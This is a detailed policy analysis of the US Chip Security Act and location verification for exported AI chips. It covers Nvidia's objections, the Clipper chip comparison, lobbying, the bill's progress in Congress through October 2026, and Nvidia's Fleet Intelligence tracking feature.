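Nvidia's argument is stronger if it focuses on consent rather than secrecy. Buyers expect a chip to work for them, and a compulsory check makes it report to someone else as well. The post accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and agrees to it. The location software Nvidia developed later that year fits this condition because customers could choose whether to install it.

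The Center for AI Safety Action Fund tried to use Nvidia's own statement against it, quoting the company as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But the advocacy group left out the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". A check that the law requires isn't optional, even if the owner runs the software. So although the bill didn't require a backdoor, Nvidia could object to it without contradicting itself.

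### More code to attack

Even a completely public location check adds code that can contain bugs. It also enlarges the system's *attack surface*, the places where an outsider can try to break in, because the chip or the server around it has to handle messages from outside. CSIS warned that chips "calling home" could give attackers a way to spy on or sabotage them. A serious bug in firmware could be especially damaging because firmware has more control over a chip than ordinary programs do.

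A legal requirement could spread the problem, because if most chips used the same software, one bug would affect them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes encryption backdoors, added that chipmakers sell the same products to American companies, hospitals and the military, so a flaw in a feature meant for exports could affect those customers too. Old chips might also keep the flaw long after manufacturers had fixed it in new ones.

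The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the important parts of location verification already exist. Nvidia markets attestation to customers who want to prove that nobody has tampered with their machines, and large cloud companies use it. A software update could add timing to the attestation exchange, so the group said location verification would create no new hardware vulnerabilities.

This reply is convincing for a data centre that already uses remote attestation, because one more signed message adds very little risk. It is less convincing for a site that currently accepts no outside messages. New software can also have vulnerabilities even if the hardware stays the same.

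Good design would reduce the danger. For example, the data centre could open the connection to the landmark server itself, so that its firewall didn't have to admit unexpected messages. The software could accept nothing except a random number of a fixed length, and send back nothing except a signed reply. A program that simple would be fairly easy for outsiders to inspect. (The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also expected chip security mechanisms to need extra components and more power, which is hard to believe of software that occasionally signs a number.)

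The May bill did not deal with this risk well. It required Commerce to analyse whether further security mechanisms might create new vulnerabilities, but not whether the location check itself might, even though Commerce had to impose that check within 180 days. The July draft gave Commerce a year and included a clause about cybersecurity, but it still didn't require a security test.

The associations were therefore right to ask for independent testing. They were less reasonable in wanting it finished before Congress passed any law, and in wanting proof that the technology worked worldwide. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that a system works worldwide without first deploying it worldwide. Congress could have resolved the dispute by writing a security test with a deadline into the bill.

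### A list worth stealing

A location system also produces information that spies might want. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy feared that hackers who broke the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government and military systems. Hackers might not need to break it if they could steal the central record of chips and their users that Commerce could keep. A foreign intelligence service with this record could see which companies and ministries had the most computing power and where new clusters were growing.

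The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the fear of government surveillance was unfounded. It said companies would receive the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce could run the system that way, but the bill didn't require it to. Both the May bill and the July draft allowed Commerce to keep a central record. The May bill also required Commerce to prioritise confidentiality, but only when introducing the second-stage mechanisms, so this requirement didn't protect the record.

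Still, the record would probably be less valuable to a thief than it sounds. An export licence application already names a chip's user and destination, and a delay-based check would mostly confirm that the chip was still within 50 miles or so of that place. Companies often announce their largest data centres, and chips that never left the United States wouldn't be in the record. The new information would mainly concern exports that needed no licence, later resales, and small or secret sites, where a leak could do harm. Commerce could reduce that risk by recording only failed checks and leaving the results of successful ones with the companies.

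### From locating a chip to disabling it

Some technology policy experts told Export Compliance Daily that location tracking could eventually lead to more intrusive controls. This slippery-slope argument was stronger than many because specific people and organisations already supported such controls. Foster wanted a start-up lock, Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted geofencing, and CNAS had proposed operating licences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also pointed to RAND's proposal for chips that would do only a limited amount of work before the user had to renew a licence.

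The May bill would have let Commerce require a kill switch at the second stage without another vote in Congress. But Commerce could also have studied the idea and rejected it, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy went too far in claiming that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch.

There is also a technical connection, because a geofence needs some kind of location check to trigger it. In the IAPS protocol, though, the server calculates the distance and sends no command back to the chip. To disable the chip, someone would have to add a command and install firmware that obeyed it. Customers and security researchers would have a chance to notice the change, at least if the chipmaker published the code.

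The July draft addressed much of this objection by adding the clause about kill switches and, apparently, dropping the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. The clause says only that the act doesn't *direct* Commerce to require these mechanisms, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill now "explicitly forbids" them. The draft also appears to let Commerce consider any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

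If the drafters had written "authorizing" instead of "directing", Commerce couldn't have used the act to impose a kill switch. It might still have tried to impose one through its existing powers over export licences. The House Select Committee had already asked BIS to make location verification a licence condition, apparently without waiting for a new law, and a later administration could try the same with a kill switch. Defeating the bill therefore wouldn't have ruled out a kill switch, but passing a bill that firmly banned one would have.

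The fear of a kill switch was reasonable in May 2025 and much less so after the July draft. But through the end of 2025, the official text in both chambers still lacked the clause added in that draft.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia, CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy all compared the new proposals to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the US government announced in April 1993. At the time, companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and they were unlikely to get one if the government couldn't break the encryption. The government would let them freely export products that used Clipper because it kept a way to decrypt the messages. Supporters of the Chip Security Act offered a similar bargain, with easier exports in return for a feature that helped the government.

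Clipper relied on *key escrow*, an arrangement in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explained how it worked. Two Clipper phones agreed on a new key for each call, called the session key. They also exchanged a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with another key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was valid (16 bits). An agency with permission to tap the call would then do the following:

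1. It recorded the call and the access field, and decrypted the field with a key that worked for every Clipper chip. This revealed the serial number.
2. It sent the serial number to two escrow agencies. Each held one share of that chip's unique key, and neither share was any use alone.
3. It combined the shares to get the chip's key, used that to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

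A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field, which was supposed to stop people from leaving the field out. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that the checksum used to validate the field was too short. It was 16 bits long and had only 65,536 possible values, so someone trying random access fields would find one that passed after about 65,536 attempts on average. The other chip would accept it, and the two users could communicate with the NSA's strong encryption, but investigators would find nothing useful in the field.

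The government played this down. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, noted that Blaze's draft mentioned a delay of 28 minutes, far too long to set up a phone call. It also quoted his conclusion that the method didn't let an attacker read encrypted messages. The delay would have mattered less for email, and the device Blaze tested was a computer card for encrypting email and other data.

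The flaw Blaze found let users shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is wrong to say that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Nvidia's statement that malicious parties could tamper with the system is vaguer but closer to the truth. Blaze did not find that hackers could use the government backdoor to spy on people, so neither account offers a good example of that.

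Clipper failed commercially as well. Only AT&T made a full product with it, a telephone encryption device that cost more than $1,000. AT&T had planned to use ordinary encryption until the government persuaded it to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), the administration was already backing away from Clipper by July 1994, and according to EFF, a digital rights group, the proposal was dead by 1996.

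Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target and Clipper needed special hardware just when software was making encryption almost free. CSIS emphasises foreign distrust and says European and Asian companies began selling alternatives. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists industry's fear for its global growth as one of four explanations, alongside advances in public cryptography, legal challenges and conflicting legislation. It notes that earlier studies had done little to establish how much each mattered. Clipper is therefore poor evidence of how many customers a security requirement drives away.

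### Does the comparison work?

The two systems give outsiders very different things.

| | Clipper's key escrow | A signed, timed reply |
|---|---|---|
| What an authorised outsider learns | What people said or wrote | Which chip replied, perhaps its firmware, and how far away it could be |
| Secrets that outsiders hold | A key for every chip, split between two agencies | None, if the chip's private key exists only inside the chip |
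| What a thief could do with the central records | Decrypt intercepted messages, after stealing both shares and the common key | Find out where chips are and who uses them |
| How a determined user avoids it | Fake the access field or use other encryption | Keep the chip offline or extract its private key |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for covered exports under the bill |

The second row is the most important. Clipper could work only if someone outside the phone could read its messages. A location check doesn't require that access, because anyone can verify a signature with the chip's public key, which can't decrypt the owner's data. If a chipmaker secretly kept copies of the private keys, a thief could use them to fake replies and attestations. But that danger already exists for any chip with an attestation key, whether or not it checks location.

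The comparison holds in other ways. An early objection to Clipper was that criminals were unlikely to choose encryption that the government had promised to break. Smugglers also have a strong incentive to avoid location checks. But a criminal could buy a different phone scrambler, while a smuggler's customers want Nvidia's chips in particular. Keeping those chips offline to avoid the checks would also make them harder to use.

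The last row of the table supports the opponents' case. NIST stressed in 1994 that Clipper was voluntary for private companies. The Chip Security Act would bar companies from exporting a covered chip without a location check, so it is more coercive than Clipper on this point.

Clipper is also a good argument for outside testing, though not for treating every reply from a chip as a backdoor. The NSA kept most of the design secret, and the weak checksum became public only after the agency gave Blaze a sample and let him publish what he found. A location protocol could contain a similarly small mistake, so the government should publish the protocol and let people attack it before millions of chips depend on it. That is close to what the trade associations were asking for.

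### What Nvidia and the SIA spent

Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists increased from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Reports from two advocacy groups give similar totals for 2025. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* reports $4.95 million, nearly eight times the $640,000 spent in 2024, and the Revolving Door Project's *Jensen Huang* reports $4.97 million.

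Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names only five people, so the rest of the 34 lobbyists who CBS News says were on Nvidia's payroll most likely worked for outside firms that it hired. One of the five, Zach Isakowitz, used to be legislative director for Michael McCaul, a longtime member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose most sharply in the quarter of the associations' letter and its own post. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Nvidia spent $1.9 million from July to September, three times as much as in the previous quarter. Its smaller rival AMD spent $1.5 million. Nvidia still spent far less than the biggest technology companies. Meta spent $5.8 million that quarter, more than Nvidia did in the whole year.

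It is impossible to say how much of the money went towards fighting the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's filing lists both the bill and the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, but doesn't give the company's position on either or divide the cost between them. Nvidia also had other urgent business in Washington, above all its sales to China. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it.

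Trade associations can oppose a bill without making any one company responsible for what they say. ITI, another technology association, told readers of its September 2025 letter on economic security that it was giving its members' collective opinions and not the position of any single company (ITI, 2025). The SIA spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history according to CBS News, including $250,000 for outside firms. Its political fund had also given $2,500 to Meeks, one of the two recipients of the July letter, and $11,000 to McCaul over ten years, which are small amounts for American politics.

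An unnamed former SIA official told CBS News that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a member of the SIA's board, came to dominate the association. The official said Nvidia even stopped the SIA from saying that it recognised the government's national security concerns. The July letter doesn't quite fit that account, because in it the SIA and its co-signatories said they strongly opposed illegal diversion and supported more money for enforcement. Nvidia may have shaped the SIA's opposition, but six other associations signed the same letter, and some of its arguments were good regardless of who paid for them.

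Nvidia told CBS News that Teter was "forthright" and engaged respectfully on issues critical to the company. It said it worked across the industry to comply with changing export rules. The SIA did not respond to CBS News' request for comment.

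## Congress takes up the bill: committee vote and defence bills (December 2025 to October 2026)

In late 2025, the GAIN AI Act was a more urgent threat to Nvidia than the Chip Security Act. It would have given American buyers of advanced AI chips priority over customers in China and other "countries of concern". In September, Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding this rule to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said on Steve Bannon's podcast that under the bill, a company couldn't export its chips to China while American customers were still waiting for them. The bill would also have barred chipmakers from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export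 control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

The Senate passed its defence bill that October with the GAIN AI Act in the manager's package, a group of amendments considered uncontroversial that the senators in charge of a bill add all at once. The act soon became very controversial. Two sources told Nextgov/FCW that the final bill would probably leave it out (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*), and the compromise that the House passed on 10 December omitted it.

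Nvidia probably had a lot to do with the result, since it had publicly opposed the act and its lobbying spending had tripled in the quarter when Wicker proposed his amendment. But the White House had its own reason to want the act dropped. Trump approved H200 sales to China that same month, and a rule that served Chinese customers last would have hindered those sales. Congress did keep some measures aimed at China. Yang (2025), in *US–China Competition Underscores House-Approved NDAA*, reported that the same bill restricted American investment in Chinese technology.

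The episode suggests that Nvidia could help stop a measure that conflicted with the president's plans. It is weaker evidence about the Chip Security Act, which fitted the administration's AI Action Plan much better. Huizenga had drafted a version of his bill as an amendment to the same defence package (House Rules Committee, 2025). That version, which also didn't become law, gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days but still required location verification on every covered chip.

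### Guilty pleas and accusations

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors had also charged two other men. The guilty pleas made it hard to keep saying, as Huang had in May, that there was no evidence of diversion.

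In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought a much larger case. They charged three people, including a co-founder and director of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that this would be the largest export-control case in US history. He also cited a Reuters report that Supermicro's buyers had included two Chinese universities with military links, both already under US trade restrictions.

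The $160 million case produced guilty pleas, so it is safer to cite than the $2.5 billion figure, which comes from an indictment that prosecutors have to prove in court. Supporters of the bill sometimes presented the larger figure as established fact. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, answered Huang's claim by citing "the $2.5 billion made from smuggled chip sales".

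The Supermicro allegations still illustrate what a location check might add. If servers recorded as going to Malaysia ended up in China, a check could have revealed the diversion the first time their chips responded to a landmark server. The reporting duty in the introduced bill would have been less useful on its own, because it relied on companies to tell BIS about diversion, and the accused included a director of the company selling the servers.

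### The committee votes 42–0

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, about a week after the Supermicro indictment. The official record, as reproduced in U.S. Congress data, gives the result as 42–0 by "Yeas and Nays", meaning the clerk recorded each member's vote. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the same count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no count. Both may have happened, since committees often approve a bill by voice and hold a recorded vote later the same day, but the official record is the more reliable source.

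Bloomberg Government wrote that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. The indictment may well have brought the vote forward or made it more awkward to vote no, but a week is too short to explain unanimous support. Most members had evidently made up their minds before the Supermicro case. In January, according to The Lobby News, the same committee had voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a tougher bill on chip sales to China.

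The committee approved a substitute for the text Huizenga had introduced. Huizenga said it "benefits from both the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Technical assistance is advice from officials on how to word a bill and make it workable, and giving it doesn't commit them to supporting the result.

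The clearest official account of the new text is *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost. According to the CBO, BIS would require exporters to use security mechanisms, "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers", so location tracking had become one option among several. The Select Committee still said in its announcement, relayed by Asianet Newsable, that Commerce would have to implement location verification. The CBO was describing the text the committee approved, but the Select Committee may have been repeating its summary of the original bill.

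The CBO expected BIS to need ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million through 2031 if Congress provided the money. They would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes nothing for more officers abroad, who would visit a data centre when its chips failed a check.

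The CBO's estimate also excludes what the checks would cost chipmakers, because the law governing such estimates doesn't count a new condition on an export licence as a federal mandate. The CBO considered only the companies that don't need a licence but would have to give Commerce information on request, and it thought they would already have this information.

The CBO also predicted that the bill would increase the number of export licences BIS denied, although supporters had promised that better tracking would let the United States approve more exports. The CBO didn't explain its prediction, and the number of extra denials might be small. But the bill would make the new conditions law without guaranteeing more approvals.

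### From mandate to assessment

Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The 28 June 2026 version of his amendment, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is far more detailed than the original bill and requires less of chipmakers. The table compares it with the introduced bill, the CBO's description of the committee text, and news reports' descriptions of the version senators planned to put in their own defence bill.

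| | Introduced bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | Senate defence-bill text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or mandate first? | Mandate | Mandate and a report on effectiveness, order not stated | Assessment, then a mandate that follows its recommendations | Companies must track chips abroad, order not reported |
| Deadline | 180 days | Not stated | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in a year | Not reported |
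| Permitted mechanisms | Location verification by software, firmware, hardware or physical means | Audits, legal attestations or location trackers, among others | Audits, company certifications, delay-based checks or others Commerce accepts | Not reported |
| Reporting duties | Licence holders must report credible information on diversion or tampering | Companies must supply information on request | Commerce may require a report when a check can't rule out diversion | Not reported |
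| Limits on kill switches | None | Not stated | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require one | Not reported |

The last column matters because negotiators would have to settle on one text. If the senators used Cotton's original wording, their version would be much stricter than Huizenga's.

#### The study comes first

In July 2025, seven trade associations had asked for a technical review before Congress required anything. Huizenga's amendment would require one, but Commerce would run it instead of NIST, and it would have a deadline. Commerce would have to consult chip companies and security experts, estimate costs, and recommend technically feasible and cost-effective mechanisms. It would then have 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule and another 95 to finish the rule, which is quick for a regulation covering advanced AI chips exported worldwide.

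The biggest change is that Commerce would have to require chip security mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its own report. If it recommended yearly inspections, the law would require them. The amendment doesn't cover what would happen if Commerce sent no report. The amendment gives the administration more discretion than anyone else, and an administration that wanted to please Nvidia could use it to require very little.

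#### No need to track

The amendment no longer requires location verification. A mechanism would instead have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. A mechanism could therefore meet the requirement without detecting that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission.

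The change is partly a concession, but it also makes technical sense. IAPS argued in 2024 that confirming a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than locating it, and that the easier check is often enough. The change would reduce false alarms and let Commerce use fewer landmark servers.

On-site audits and company certifications are harder to defend on technical grounds. They do address the associations' complaint that many data centres keep their machines off the internet, because an inspector can count chips that can't reply to a server. But smugglers have already fooled an inspector with copied serial numbers, and an audit shows only which chips are in the building that day.

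Certification would mainly help large American cloud companies. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could periodically confirm that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept continuous and secure control of them. The CBO calls these confirmations attestations, but they are written assurances, not cryptographic proofs from the chip. This is reasonable for a company like Google, which already tracks the chips in its own data centres. But an American headquarters alone is not much of a safeguard, since Supermicro is also based in the US. The June version would also accept certifications from any other entity that Commerce considered reliable, which could include a data-centre company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

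Other provisions narrow the requirement further:

- Companies that only manufacture chips for others would be exempt. The best-known is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.
- Commerce couldn't use the provision to regulate chips inside the United States. This partly answers the fear that a flaw in an export feature would spread to American hospitals and the military, though a chipmaker might still install the same firmware everywhere.
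- The requirement wouldn't cover ordinary processors, network switches or chips that nobody markets for data centres.
- Commerce would have to explain how its rules could work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

Most of these changes can be matched to an earlier complaint, but there is no proof of who obtained them. Huizenga thanked the administration and industry in general terms without naming who had asked for particular wording. Some of the changes were already in the July 2025 draft, written before the associations sent their letter.

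#### Reports and kill switches

The amendment lets Commerce decide whether to impose a reporting duty, which the introduced bill made mandatory. That is weaker, but the reports could be more useful. Commerce could require a company to tell BIS whenever a check *failed to confirm* that a chip hadn't gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. This would settle whether a chip that doesn't respond counts as suspicious, which the first bill left open. Commerce could also apply the duty to companies that don't hold a licence.

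Commerce would keep the power to record the location and user of every covered chip abroad. It could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or transporting the chips. The amendment applies the confidentiality rules of the 2018 export control law to this information, which would limit public disclosure but wouldn't prevent hacking.

The clause on kill switches has barely changed since the July 2025 draft, so it still doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one. Within two years Commerce would study possible improvements, including any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it could then require companies to adopt them. Under the introduced bill, Commerce would have had to require any further mechanism it judged appropriate. The change to "may" gives chipmakers another chance to argue against new requirements.

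The study of improvements would also have to examine whether they might create new vulnerabilities. The bill does not explicitly require the same examination for the first set of mechanisms, although Commerce would have to consult cybersecurity experts and follow good security practice.

Finally, Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips that carry no such checks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. This is a sensible answer to the fear that customers would leave for Huawei, because the waiver would depend on evidence that foreign rivals were supplying enough chips to matter.

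### Who stood where

Support among conservatives outside Congress was broad by the spring of 2026. FDD Action published its endorsement the day before the committee vote. In her commentary for Heritage, Dorsey argued that a country that can track a pizza delivery can track its most important technology. She pointed out that Nvidia already offered customers an optional location service, but no rule required its use. She also praised the bill for letting companies pick their own method. That was a little optimistic, because the June amendment lets Commerce decide which methods are acceptable and set different ones for different regions and companies.

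Democrats were just as supportive. Half the original House sponsors were Democrats, and no Democrat on the committee voted against the bill. In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who rarely agrees with Banks, worked with him to get the chip bills into the defence package.

The technology industry remained the main opponent, and one trade association claimed that the bill's requirements weren't feasible. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents all kinds of businesses, had wider interests in the defence bill. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent in October, it urged the two chambers to agree on a final text and objected to provisions including limits on stock buybacks by defence contractors. Its support for passing a defence bill did not necessarily extend to the chip provisions.

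The administration helped with the wording but took no public position. As late as mid-July, it hadn't said what it thought of the chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. This silence helped the sponsors because Republicans could vote for the bill without defying Trump. But the GAIN AI Act had failed when it conflicted with the president's plans for China, and nobody outside the White House could be sure that this bill wouldn't fail for the same reason.

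### Three chip bills and one defence bill

By the summer of 2026, supporters were promoting the Chip Security Act together with two other bills.

The AI Overwatch Act would require Commerce to notify Congress, and certify that certain conditions were met, before licensing sensitive AI chip sales to countries such as China. The version planned for the Senate defence bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwells and similar chips to those countries for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version.

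The MATCH Act would push allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. If the allies refused, the United States could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.

Feith described the bills as complementary, because Overwatch covers direct sales to China, the Chip Security Act covers smuggling, and MATCH makes it harder for China to produce its own chips. Combining them also had a political drawback, because a company willing to accept location checks might still oppose the package over the sales ban.

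In the House, the chip bills' supporters submitted an amendment to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists the amendment, which would require licences for certain chip exports and is apparently based on Overwatch. Its 37 sponsors came from both parties and included Mast and Meeks, the two leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

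Huizenga's chip security amendment doesn't seem to have reached the floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments up for debate, has only one under his name, about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, and one under Foster's, about nuclear forensics. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, apparently without the Chip Security Act. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told members who disliked parts of the bill that this was "just a single step in a long process", according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

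In the Senate, Wicker's committee had sent its own defence bill, S. 4784, to the floor on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A month later, the news item on Banks's website reported that the manager's amendment to that bill would include all three chip bills. Rocco welcomed this on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The amendment also gave Cotton's bill a way to bypass the Senate Banking Committee, which had held it since May 2025 and which Feith was still urging to act in June.

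But Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill on 14 July because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Neither objection concerned chips, and many of these Democrats wanted the chip provisions to pass. ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, a trade-association update, predicted that the Senate would return to its bill in the autumn and that the two chambers would vote on a compromise only after the November elections.

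The Senate still hadn't passed its version by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. The two chambers had nevertheless begun reconciling their texts. The Chamber of Commerce's letter of 6 October mentioned the manager's amendment, a package of proposed changes, separately from S. 4784. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* later described the "Senate version" as containing all three chip bills. That is fair shorthand, but in October the Chip Security Act was in the proposed amendment to a bill the Senate hadn't debated. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act had won a vote of the full Senate but didn't reach the final law.

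## Evidence on feasibility, cost and blind spots (December 2025 to October 2026)

In March 2026, the month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) came out against the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, said the SIA could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", according to DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. He added that SIA members strongly opposed the illicit diversion of their chips.

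Neuffer's description doesn't fit the committee's text very well, because that text didn't require anything in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which includes physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. The text also limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. If no on-chip method worked, a company could still comply by letting inspectors in.

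Still, inspectors can't keep track of hundreds of thousands of chips, so the bill would achieve much less if delay-based checks didn't work.

### How new is it?

The separate parts of a delay-based check already existed. Nvidia sold attestation, and network researchers had been locating ordinary internet devices by signal delay for years. The unsigned protocol paper cites 2022 work by Kohls and colleagues with a median error of less than 100 km. According to Mulligan, Nvidia would need only a firmware update to connect its chips to landmark servers, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

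The new part is combining these techniques to verify the location of AI chips whose owners may want to hide them. A method that works with owners who cooperate may fail with one who stands to make millions of dollars by faking a chip's location. Neuffer was therefore right that the mechanism was new, although it builds on existing techniques.

### Has anyone tested it?

Google reportedly tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. Because Google has no reason to deceive its own system, this is mainly evidence that a company can keep an accurate inventory of a very large number of chips.

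Kellerman described a more relevant test, in which a start-up used Google data centres to locate an H100 to within 500 km. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on H100s, perhaps the same one. The start-up's test suggests that a real AI chip can answer quickly and consistently enough for the method to work. There seems to be no public account of how far the chip was from each data centre or how often the start-up repeated the measurement, so 500 km could be a typical result or an unusually good one.

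That accuracy would be enough in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hanoi, which is much closer to China. Much of the smuggling problem is in places more like Kuala Lumpur. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire ranks Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. Most of their big cities are far from China.

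The bill's supporters usually quote errors of 80 to 100 km, several times smaller than in the H100 result. One likely reason for the difference is that Google didn't choose its data centre sites for locating chips. Landmark servers near the chips and the restricted borders should reduce the error, but nobody appears to have published a test of such a network on AI chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

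In December 2025, three months before the SIA's statement, Nvidia disclosed that it was building a location feature of its own. It had been demonstrating the feature privately for some months, TRT World reported. The feature belongs to a product now called Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators use to monitor the condition of their GPUs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on an article in The Register, explains more of the design. Together, the two accounts describe this process:

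1. Nvidia gives each data-centre GPU a digital certificate during manufacture.
2. The customer installs a software agent, a small program that runs in the background on its servers.
3. The agent collects telemetry, which means readings about the machine's own condition. These include power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay.
4. The system signs the readings with the GPU's built-in credentials and sends them to Nvidia's attestation servers.
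5. Nvidia checks the signature to identify the GPU, and uses the delay in communicating with its servers to estimate roughly where the GPU is.

The feature relies on *confidential computing*, hardware protections that keep data private during processing and let a chip prove what state it is in, which is called attestation. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell first because that generation has more security and attestation features. It was also considering support for Hopper and for Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Hopper support matters a lot for enforcement because the smugglers in the Texas case dealt in Hopper chips.

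PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* doubted that a "lag timer" could locate a GPU more precisely than by country, but knowing the country is enough for most export rules.

The first is who measures the delay. In the protocol IAPS favoured, the landmark server uses its own clock, so a dishonest owner can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. CafeF lists network delay among the readings the customer's agent collects. If the agent does the timing, an owner who tampered with it might be able to report a false delay, and the chip's signature would make it look authentic. Neither account explains whether Nvidia's servers time the reply independently.

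The location of Nvidia's servers matters too. California is more than 13,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so even a reply with no added delay would only place a chip there within a circle large enough to include all of China. Nvidia would need servers in or near Southeast Asia to confirm that the chip was not in China.

By late November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by Nvidia's count, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*. That is a substantial trial, but it covers less than 1.5 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped a year earlier. Nvidia has not published how accurate the location estimates are or how often they fail. Use was also voluntary until that November, when Nvidia began requiring the tool for some foreign cloud providers, so smugglers could avoid it by not signing up.

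Calling location verification "untested" in March 2026 was too strong, because companies had already tried the basic method on real chips and Nvidia was building it into a product. But there was no public test against a skilled and well-funded opponent, which is the test that export enforcement depends on.

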